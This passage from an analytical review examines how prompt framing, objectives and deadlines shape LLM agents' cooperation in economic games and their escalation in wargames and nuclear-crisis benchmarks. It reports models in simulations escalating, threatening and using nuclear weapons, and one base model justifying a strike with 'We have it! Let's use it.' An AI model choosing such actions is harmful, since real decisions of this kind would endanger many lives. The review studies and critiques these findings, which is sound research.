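Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, came closer to changing only the description. In Teo's public-goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group gains 0.6 overall. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. The selfish choice in a single round is to give nothing, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

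The paragraphs that explain these rules were identical in all three versions of the prompt. The opening and the final request differed.

| Version | How the prompt opens | What it asks the agent to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "taking part in a 4-person decision task" | How many tokens "to place in the shared pot" |
| Cooperative | "one of 4 teammates working together" | How many tokens "to contribute to your group" |
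| Competitive | "one of 4 players competing", each trying "to earn the most tokens for yourself" | How many to keep or put in the pot, "aiming to maximise your own earnings" |

The cooperative version adds that everyone does better when the team contributes more. The competitive version describes tokens in the pot as "shared with your rivals". It also gives the agent an explicit goal, maximising its own earnings, that the neutral version lacks. Under the strict definition, any difference between the competitive and neutral versions could come from this goal instead of the framing.

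Teo ran the game with six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Averaged over all sizes and settings, neither frame significantly changed how much agents contributed in the first round or in the second half of the game. The estimated effects on first-round contributions were about a tenth as large as the difference between models with and without training to follow instructions.

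The average hid a difference between model sizes, as smaller models contributed more in the competitive version than in the cooperative one, while larger models contributed less. Teo concludes that only the larger models understood the framing. Another possible explanation is that they were better at following the added instruction to maximise their earnings, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Teo does not break down contributions by both frame and model size, so the size of these differences is unclear. In the neutral version, the instruction-trained models' final-round contributions ranged from 8.0 tokens for the largest model to 15.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

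A second comparison in the same study changed less, varying only the name of one option. After seeing what the others had put in, each player could pay one token to take three from another player. Teo called this option a punishment, a deduction, a fee or an assignment of points, and the costs were the same under each name.

| Model size (parameters) | "Punishment" | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" |
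|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.1 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 7 billion | 12.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| 14 billion | 10.7 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The figures are average contributions to the pot in the final round. They vary by several tokens, but they don't consistently rise or fall with the harshness of the word. Three of the four models contributed most when the prompt used the word "punishment", and the differences between "punishment" and the drier "deduction" are about a token or less. The figures have no margins of error, so some of the larger differences could also be due to chance. They don't support a simple theory in which hostile vocabulary reduces cooperation.

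*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested a friendlier framing by rewording the rules of a public-goods game as a "community project initiative" in which community members made investments. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens under the original wording and 18.8 under the new one, but this is a weak test because it had almost no room to contribute more. OpenAI's o1-mini, which tended to defect, contributed somewhat more under the new wording but still cooperated much less than Llama. That increase may be due to chance, since the new wording was run only once.

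### Hunger

*Words Matter* (Kořínek and Štekerová, 2026) found that a survival prompt about hunger increased cooperation, the opposite of what would be expected if signs of danger made models aggressive. Mistral, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 played a prisoner's dilemma against one another for 25 rounds, with a neutral prompt, a positively worded one or the survival prompt, and the same payoffs throughout. Wording had a statistically significant effect in 13 of the 16 pairings. Positive wording raised cooperation by 4 to 9 percentage points, while the survival wording raised it by up to 80. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were highly sensitive to the prompt, and Llama 3.2 hardly responded.

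The increase of 80 points is the largest, not the average, but even a much smaller one would count against a simple link between threat and aggression. One explanation is that the game is repeated. With the standard payoffs, two players who cooperate for 25 rounds earn 75 points each, and two who always defect earn 25 each. An agent that takes points to mean food therefore has a strong reason to keep a cooperative partner. Both players might also share the danger of hunger, unlike a rival's threat to eliminate the agent.

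The prompt may therefore have changed the facts of the game by changing what the points were worth. Alternatively, any added story may encourage cooperation, since the positive wording also raised cooperation above the neutral level. A vivid control prompt that doesn't mention food or danger would help separate these explanations.

### Pictures shown before the game

*The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the weapons experiments for models. Ong tested six models that accept images as well as text, using 30 generated pictures of people being kind and helpful and 30 of people being selfish and aggressive. The pictures were unrelated to the task, and Ong recorded 200 decisions for each one.

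The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which players lost money. Ong's earlier *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) had used both the classic version, with prisoners and sentences, and a modified one. For the picture experiment, Ong used only modified wording, to limit the influence of what models had learned about the game in training. The options were labelled only C and D. In every condition, the prompt described the game as a competition with repeated play, but every decision was a first move.

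| Model | Defection with no picture | After kind pictures | After aggressive pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| Pixtral 12B | 37% | 63% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86% | 79% | 79% |

Aggressive pictures led to more defection than kind ones in every model except Llama 3.2. GPT-4o defected in 0.3% of decisions after kind pictures and 1.6% after aggressive ones. Ong reports values of Cohen's d above 1 for four of the models, but these are not comparable with values from experiments on people, because each data point is the average of 200 decisions about one picture. Averaging removes most of the random variation and makes d larger. In Qwen, a d of nearly 2 corresponds to a difference of about 9 percentage points in the defection rate.

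The result is harder to interpret as aggression when compared with decisions made without a picture. Qwen defected about as often after aggressive pictures as with no picture, so the difference seems to arise because kind pictures made it more cooperative. In Pixtral, even kind pictures raised defection by 26 points, and aggressive ones added only another 10. Ong suggests that images may distract some models. The pictures also combined aggression with selfishness, so a model may have responded to an example of somebody putting themselves first. None of the pictures was chosen to test the effect of weapons.

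Colour had a larger effect than aggression in one model. Ong showed the payoffs in a table with one joint outcome in green and the other in red. Gemini defected in 38% of decisions when mutual cooperation was green and in 96% when mutual defection was green. Defection also rose by 7 percentage points in GPT-4o and 9 in Pixtral. Green conventionally means "go" and red means "stop", so a cue with no hostile content can change a model's choice by seeming to recommend an option.

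Telling the models to ignore the picture significantly reduced its effect only in GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better in Qwen and Pixtral. It shrank the gap in defection rates between aggressive and kind pictures to about 2 percentage points in Qwen and 1 in Pixtral, but both models defected more often overall. Qwen's defection rate after kind pictures rose from 30% to 57%, and Pixtral's from 63% to 80%.

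### From games to other tasks

None of these experiments tested a wide range of wordings for a fixed situation. Robinson and Burden used thousands of stories, but the available actions changed with the relationship. Teo kept the rules the same but used only one text for each frame, which is risky because small changes of wording can matter a great deal in these games. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models a suggested choice in two social dilemmas and found that the wording of the suggestion mattered more than which model received it. A trivial rewording could take the same model from mostly disregarding the suggestion to mostly following it. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that surface wording could change models' responses even when two descriptions were logically equivalent. A stronger test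 would take each of Robinson and Burden's stories, swap only the words for the relationship, and state in both versions what the two parties have done to each other.

It is also doubtful that cooperation in one game predicts behaviour in another. Llama's cooperation rate varied by almost 50 percentage points between topics that were supposed to have the same payoffs. According to Teo, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that their cooperation rates varied 48-fold. An ally effect in GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to other models, let alone other tasks.

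The decisions in these games differ from those an agent faces at work. In the games, the prompt lists two options or a range of numbers, explains the consequences and asks for an immediate answer. The delivery agent has to decide whether to close the road without being shown what each side would gain, and it may have to weigh harm to people instead of lost points. Models also often recognise the games as games. In Robinson and Burden's experiment, between 16.5% and 70.5% of a model's explanations mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma. Recognition made only a small difference to the models' choices there, but those choices had no real consequences. An experimenter could test whether the games predict behaviour at work by giving the same models both kinds of task, with the same labels, and checking whether those that turn against an "enemy" in the game also close the road more often.

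## Simulated wars: military roles, objectives and deadlines

In a simulated war, the prompt puts each agent in charge of a country with armed forces, rivals and ambitions, and the agent chooses actions over many turns. This setup is closer to military use than a prisoner's dilemma is. Models in these simulations often escalate, meaning they move to more coercive or violent actions, and some use nuclear weapons. But none of the main experiments has a civilian version for comparison, so they are weak evidence about the effect of military vocabulary itself. The largest changes in behaviour came when researchers changed an agent's objective, deadline or instructions.

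### Eight nations and an escalation score

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built the simulation that later researchers have copied or criticised. Eight agents ran eight fictional nations, named after colours, for 14 turns that each represented a day. All eight agents in a simulation used the same model: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat, or GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. On each turn, an agent wrote down private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade negotiations to cyberattacks and a full nuclear attack. It could take up to three actions and send any number of messages. A separate model then summarised the consequences for all the agents.

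At the start of each simulation, one nation had just invaded another, one had carried out a cyberattack on another, or nothing had happened yet. Rivera and colleagues called the third start neutral, but it differed from the others only in having no opening incident. The system prompt still gave every agent a military and foreign-policy role and said that its actions would have real consequences. The nation descriptions also included conflicts. Orange wanted to regain its historic borders by all available means, including military intervention, and Red did not accept that Pink was independent. Comparing the three starts therefore shows what an invasion or cyberattack adds to a tense military setting, but not how that setting changes behaviour relative to a civilian one.

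To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues gave each kind of action a number of points, which the agents never saw.

| Kind of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation, such as disarmament | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A nation's score for a day is the sum of the points for its actions. A nation that sends a message, postures twice and takes one non-violent escalatory action scores 0 + 8 + 12 = 20. The next table gives the average daily score per nation over ten simulations of each kind, and the average number of nuclear actions in a whole neutral simulation.

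| Model | Neutral start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack | Nuclear actions, neutral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The choice of model had a far larger effect than the opening incident. An invasion raised the average by only one or two points, and a cyberattack raised it in two models and lowered it in three. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Because an invasion is a serious event, its small effect suggests that the neutral start was already tense, or that the models gave little weight to the incident.

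The average score can also mislead someone using it to choose a model. From a neutral start, Llama 2 Chat has the lowest average, although about 2.6% of its actions were violent and a few were nuclear. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high but took no violent actions. It took roughly three times as many actions as Llama, and all its points came from posturing and non-violent escalation.

### The nuclear ladder and the 95% figure

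In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

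The actions form a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models received descriptions of the rungs but not these values. At 125, a country announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, and at 450 it fires one at a military target. At 850 it threatens major cities, and at 1,000 it attacks them.

Press accounts have used the figure of 95% for both nuclear use and nuclear signalling, and Payne's paper reports both. Both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in 20 games as well. The one game that stayed below 450 was between two copies of GPT-5.2, and neither went above 125 in 40 turns.

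"Use" is slightly too strong a word for the second figure, because the range above 450 includes two rungs, 850 and 950, where a country only threatens or prepares. Payne counts three times when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if no nuclear weapon was fired later in those games, 17 of the 21 games would still have involved nuclear use, so the true share is between 81% and 95%.

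All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three rungs to represent errors and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725, a campaign of tactical strikes, in the other.

The rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher action on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne finds it remarkable and somewhat alarming that no model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions. This is less surprising given that conceding usually meant losing territory, although a leader who cared most about avoiding nuclear war might still have conceded something at least once in 21 games.

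### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the prompt set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table compares the two groups. Wins exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
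| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. The averages for Claude and Gemini hardly moved, so the result does not show that deadlines make models in general more aggressive.

Payne argues that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a strong but conditional preference for restraint, which gave way when defeat was near. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the role of training. A simpler explanation is that the deadline changed which moves made sense, because a country that is losing on the last turn can't recover later and only territory decides the winner. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in a race for mineral deposits, where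 it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". The agent that raised its output near the end of the market game was also responding to a known ending. On the strict definition, a response to a rule such as a deadline is not a framing effect.

The games with and without deadlines also had different scenarios. The games without a deadline were about a wavering alliance or a shift in the balance of power. The games with a deadline were about the mineral deposits, a tense military standoff, an enemy preparing a nuclear attack, and a plot to overthrow the government. The prompt about the nuclear attack included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the one about the plot included "all options must be considered". Either phrase could raise nuclear use even without a deadline.

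Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the story, but argues that the models behaved too consistently across scenarios for the story to be the main cause. The mineral race gives this some support, because GPT-5.2 reached between 450 and 725 in both of its games there even though the prompt did not mention nuclear weapons. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the coming-attack scenario, when the simulation did not enforce the deadline, although the prompt said that its survival depended on striking first. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, but Payne gives no figures for it, and the published list of games without a deadline does not include that scenario. Running all seven scenarios with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

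### National roles and human experts

Payne's prompts gave each leader a country, a biography and a personality. Alpha's president was cautious and intellectual, and Beta's premier was unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. To the objection that such detail primed the models to act like Cold War leaders, Payne mainly replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style, and that models with identical briefings behaved very differently.

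These replies show that the role did not dictate behaviour, but it may still have influenced it. If the Cold War setting had added 100 points to every model's average action, the models would still have differed from one another just as much. Detecting such an effect would require comparing the results with those from a version without that setting.

The role descriptions did appear in the models' reasoning. A Claude agent playing the premier of Beta wrote about its "unpredictable reputation", which came only from the prompt. By Payne's count, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. Another Claude agent wrote that its "role as aggressor" meant it had to press its advantage. This agent read its role as an objective, though its stated reason may not be the real cause of its actions. The same could happen with any prompt that makes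 an agent a commander.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in the same wargame. In 21 teams, 107 national security experts advised a US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams of six, writing out each team's discussion before giving its decisions. Both the human and simulated teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then recommended a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

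GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. The comparison included few human teams, so it could have missed moderate differences. In the first half of the game, the models were more likely than the experts to escalate. GPT-3.5 was more likely to let the weapon fire automatically, and GPT-4 more often used it for automated targeting. Both models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect. The second half showed no clear pattern. Since the experts and models received the same military briefing, the briefing alone cannot explain the differences between them.

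Lamparth and colleagues also varied the simulated players' personalities. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions, whereas changing China's behaviour affected both models and the experts. This is weak evidence that models respond to facts and ignore labels, because one model wrote the lines for a whole team, and Lamparth and colleagues found the discussions shallow and absurdly harmonious. An agent that is itself told to be a pacifist might behave differently, and experiments with role labels outside war test this more directly.

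### Objectives or training text

Two explanations for escalation have received particular attention in 2026. One is that the models' training data contains too much about war and deterrence, and the other is that models are instructed to win the games.

League and Dawson (2026) defend the second explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* with three small wargames. In the scenario, a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, had become a military crisis. In the first game, the AI players set their own aims and described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second game, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the last game, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own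 terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

In the game with the new weapons, giving one side more weapons did not lead to more aggression, which contrasts with the weapons effect. But the two cases are different, because the new weapons changed what Red could do and the guns in the 1967 experiment were only in view.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour the explanation based on training text. As League and Dawson quote them, they describe this text as full of coercive strategy and deterrence theory, with comparatively little about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar two years earlier, as a hypothesis for others to test. They argued that scholars of international relations mostly study how nations escalate, and that models may have picked up that emphasis.

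If researchers varied the wording and the goal of one contest separately, the two explanations would predict different results. The table gives each prediction in its simplest form.

| Version of the contest | If objectives cause escalation | If training text about war causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Military wording, no goal of winning | Little escalation | Much escalation |
| Military wording, a goal of winning | Much escalation | Much escalation |
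| Civilian wording, a goal of winning | Much escalation | Little escalation |
| Civilian wording, no goal of winning | Little escalation | Little escalation |

Payne's games belong in the second row, because they always had an aggressor and a contest over territory. Rivera and colleagues' games roughly fit there too, because their nations had conflicting ambitions. Both explanations predict escalation in that row, so these results can't be used to choose between them. League and Dawson's first two games belong in the first row, and they ended peacefully, which favours the explanation based on objectives. None of these studies tested the conditions in the civilian rows.

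League and Dawson say that three cases with a few runs each cannot distinguish between the explanations. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no set goals and no menu of actions, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. A test with three runs of each version, for example, might show nuclear use in all three runs with a goal and in none of the three without one. If the goal had no effect, three nuclear runs out of six would still all fall in the group with the goal one time in 20.

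More runs would give stronger evidence that the objective matters, but they would not rule out an influence from training text. The objective sets Red's goal, and training may determine how Red pursues it. A model trained on more text about arbitration might have pursued the same border settlement in court.

Objectives alone cannot explain the differences between models. In Payne's scenario about the wavering alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini with the same goals and rules reached the threat to destroy cities. Training text alone doesn't explain the differences either. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base presumably learned from much the same text, yet nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the base model's actions and none of GPT-4's. Later training seems to have made a large difference, although the base model was also erratic in general,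 once justifying a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

The rules of a simulation can also shape how its wars end. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes scenarios in which models usually kept nuclear strikes limited. Decisive victories were rare, and most conflicts ended in a stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, but the rules awarded victory to whichever side was ahead at the end.

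### Reflection and randomness

If a goal can push models towards nuclear war, an instruction might also restrain them. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with limited safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed either the temperature setting or a short passage in a prompt of about 1,800 words, and ran each version ten times.

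| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original prompt already asked the agents to write private thoughts before acting, and the reflection prompts changed only the topic of those thoughts. The most effective version required thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk", which comes close to giving the agents a new objective. This is roughly the reverse of telling Red to settle the dispute on its terms, and it had the opposite effect. The setting remained military throughout, so a prompt about war does not fully determine how violently a model will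 act.

The research summary had little effect. That could mean that direction helps models more than knowledge does, but the summary was only about 50 words long, was mostly about signalling and misunderstanding, and contained no instruction to avoid escalation.

The effect of temperature may be partly mechanical, because a low temperature makes a model pick its most likely action more often. If a model usually negotiates and occasionally attacks, a low temperature removes most of the attacks. It would make a model more violent if attacking were its most likely action.

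Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, and they acknowledge some of its limits. They tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A nation that did nothing would score zero on their scale, which is better than the score under any of their treatments.

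The average is also a poor guide to the rarest and worst actions. The model took about six nuclear actions in ten simulations with the original prompt and none with the de-escalation prompt. But even if the true rate with the de-escalation prompt were one simulation in five, ten simulations would include no nuclear attack about 11% of the time.

### Separating the parts of a military scenario

These designs are best at isolating the effects of opening incidents and added instructions. Rivera and colleagues changed the incident, and Elbaum and Panter changed a few dozen words of instruction, while both kept the nations, roles and actions the same. League and Dawson changed Red's weapons and then its objective, but had too few runs to separate the two effects. Payne's deadlines came with their own stories and rules, so their effect is hard to isolate. The effect of choosing from a menu is even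 harder to judge, because the evidence comes from comparing studies that also used different models and goals.

None of these designs isolates the effect of the military role, which is the part that matters most for framing. A civilian version would be difficult to write. Two shipping companies could compete for the same ports under Payne's rules for winning territory, but nothing they could plausibly do to each other is as harmful as a nuclear strike. The lower stakes could make the companies more aggressive than the nuclear powers, or the lack of a comparable weapon could make them less aggressive, so a difference in behaviour could not be attributed to the military role alone.

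A more practical test would keep the war and change only the language used to describe it. One version could ask a "commander" to "neutralise enemy forces", and another could ask an "official" to decide whether to "kill the soldiers of the other country". Both would need the same goal, authority, deadline and list of consequences. This would measure the effect of military vocabulary within a war, which is narrower than the effect of a military setting but much easier to interpret. Researchers can also change a single sentence in an otherwise almost identical crisis, which makes it easier to trace a difference in behaviour to its cause.

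## Nuclear and territorial crises with single sentences changed

Three studies from 2026 compared models' choices in the same crisis with and without a short passage. Even one sentence about an enemy threat can supply a fact, suggest what the developer wants, or draw attention to an option already on the list.

### An existential threat and a nuclear strike

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 nuclear crises written by international relations specialists. In one crisis, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model acted as an adviser on nuclear decisions and recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. Every prompt ran five times, with the options in random order.

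Each crisis had three versions. The baseline had no added sentences. The other two added an assessment that the country's survival was at stake, followed by a sentence about a nuclear strike. For a larger, strategic strike, that sentence was usually "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike." For a smaller, tactical strike, it was usually "A possible option is conducting a tactical nuclear strike." The table shows how often each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and how often all five of its runs of a prompt recommended the same action.

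| Model | Baseline | Survival and strategic strike | Survival and tactical strike | All five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | 21.2% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 7.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | 22.8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% | 47% |
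| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.6% | 15.6% | 37% |

The strategic version significantly raised the rate in DeepSeek, GPT and GLM, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The tactical version did so only in DeepSeek. Averaged over the eight models, the rate rose from 13.1% to 15.7% with the strategic version and 14.3% with the tactical one. The other models may also have responded to the sentences. Jensen and colleagues used a stricter standard for significance because they made 24 comparisons. Without this correction, the 95% intervals for Claude, ERNIE and Qwen in the strategic version would also lie just above zero.

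Almost all of these recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended actually using nuclear weapons most often, in only 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

The added sentences leave the events and options unchanged, but they add relevant information as well as new wording, namely an assessment that the country may not survive and the news that some officials want a strike. Jensen and colleagues never tested the survival sentence by itself, so the experiment can't show which of the two sentences mattered.

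The comparison between strategic and tactical strikes has a similar problem. DeepSeek and ERNIE recommended nuclear options significantly more often with the strategic version. This could be because the weapon is larger, but it could also be because the usual wording has officials advocating the strategic strike and describes the tactical strike only as possible. A useful control would have the same officials advocate a ceasefire. If recommendations moved towards whatever the officials favoured, the models would be deferring to advice, and the nuclear content of the sentence would matter less.

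Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Prompts with such mixed answers produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, so the added sentences may mostly have affected crises where its answers already varied. Gemini was the most consistent model, and its rate of nuclear recommendations did not change. Llama does not fit this pattern well, because it was also fairly inconsistent but its rate fell slightly.

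The country a model advised had a larger effect than the added sentences. Across all models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31.1% for North Korea, 19.9% for Pakistan and 9.6% for the United States. GLM recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 55% of its answers for North Korea and in under 10% for Israel. Comparing nine countries will show a wider range than comparing two wordings, but even without North Korea, the gap between Pakistan and the United States was about four times the average effect of the strategic version.

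Naming a country changes only a word or two, but it had more influence than two sentences written to raise the alarm. A country's name implies many facts about it. In a smaller set of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Pakistan, by contrast, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Some of the differences between countries may therefore reflect real doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call them bias. The results also can't rule out that models rely on a country's reputation.

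### The Greenland coercion prime

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) reports a much larger shift, in a study where eight models played out the American push to acquire Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. The players were the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions without seeing the others' choices for that round. Four counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements, and threatening to leave or weaken an alliance. The other four were making an offer, appealing to an institution, appealing to values, and conceding.

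In the English-language games, 10.7% of actions were escalatory with the baseline prompt and 28.6% with what Adl and Williams call a coercion prime. They variously describe this prime as presenting American acquisition of Greenland "as a real possibility", framing the scenario "around possible U.S. coercion", and making the situation "a live geopolitical acquisition opportunity".

These descriptions suggest that the prime changes the apparent facts for every player and probably the apparent objective for at least one. Possible coercion is a new fact for Denmark, which might sensibly respond with a military build-up that the study would count as escalation. An opportunity to acquire territory suggests an objective to the model playing the United States. The increase of almost 18 points is evidence that models respond to a more threatening situation, but not that they respond to threatening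 language. Separate rates for each role would help explain the increase. A rise mainly from the United States would more likely reflect a changed objective, while a rise mainly from Denmark and Greenland would look more like defence.

Every model also scored higher under the prime on an index that combines lying, escalation and violations of norms. The increase ranged from 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.183 for Kimi K2.6. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because six models played in each game and reacted to one another's earlier moves. Games with military posturing in the first round tended to become more escalatory later, so one model's response to the prime could have raised the scores of others. The reported p-value, below 10⁻³⁰⁰, also assumes that actions were independent, even though each game contributed thirty of them.

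Some games in the archive also seem to contain output from a mock adapter, software that stands in for a real model. Adl and Williams treat their Danish and Chinese results as exploratory for this reason. But the 77,137 actions in their main English sample match the total for all 2,572 English games, after they excluded 23 actions. Those games include 317 that their own check labelled as mock and 70 that it could not classify, together about 15%. If these games were spread evenly across the conditions, they could not have produced the whole rise, but they make its true size uncertain.

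Adl and Williams also tested a passage about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Escalation with this passage was 10.9%, and they conclude that legal framing can offset the effect of coercive framing. However, the legal and coercive passages were separate conditions, so this result seems to show only that the legal passage left escalation near its baseline level. A fourth condition, which mixed the two, is the proper test of whether legal language can undo the effect of a coercive passage.

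When Russia's system prompt made it a spoiler, a player that benefits from division among the others, 16.1% of actions were escalatory, compared with 22.2% otherwise. Adl and Williams had expected this adversarial role to increase escalation. They suggest that an obvious spoiler may have encouraged the other players to show restraint and turn to institutions.

### Replaying tense moments in Civilization V

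The crises in both studies put conflict at the centre of the prompt. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead used *Civilization V*, a strategy game that players can win through science, diplomacy, culture or conquest. A model sets a country's priorities, and ordinary software moves its armies. One setting controls when the software may launch nuclear weapons, from never at 0 to whenever its tactical conditions are met at 100. The default is 50.

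From earlier games between models, Chen and colleagues picked 130 tense moments when a model had raised this setting by at least 10 points or put it at 80 or above. They gave 13 models the prompt from just before each of these decisions, made three changes to it in every combination, and ran each version three times. A typical prompt was about 50,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), and the changes affected less than 1% of it in any version.

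With the original prompt, the models' average increase in the setting ranged from 0.4 points for Kimi K2.6 to 7.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These increases were smaller than those in the original games, partly because of how the researchers chose the moments. Some of the original increases were due to chance, and a new attempt would not usually repeat them.

The most effective change was an ethical prompt, which lowered the setting by 9.5 points on average. It instructed the model to consider the "ETHICAL IMPACT" of its decisions and stated that nuclear weapons cause catastrophic and indiscriminate harm. An earlier version without the statement about nuclear weapons had little effect. Because the prompt tells the model what to consider, it works more like a new objective than a frame. Even so, when this prompt was the only change, explicitly ethical terms appeared in fewer than a third of the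 models' reasoning records.

Stressing real-world stakes had no clear effect by itself. This version of the prompt told the model that it led a civilisation, that "this is NOT A GAME", and that its actions had real-world impacts. But Chen and colleagues also made the objective less competitive, by rewording the guidance about scores to put less emphasis on victory, and the vocabulary more adversarial, by replacing "player" with "opponent" throughout. The effects of these two edits could have cancelled out, and the experiment can't separate them from the effect of saying the stakes were real.

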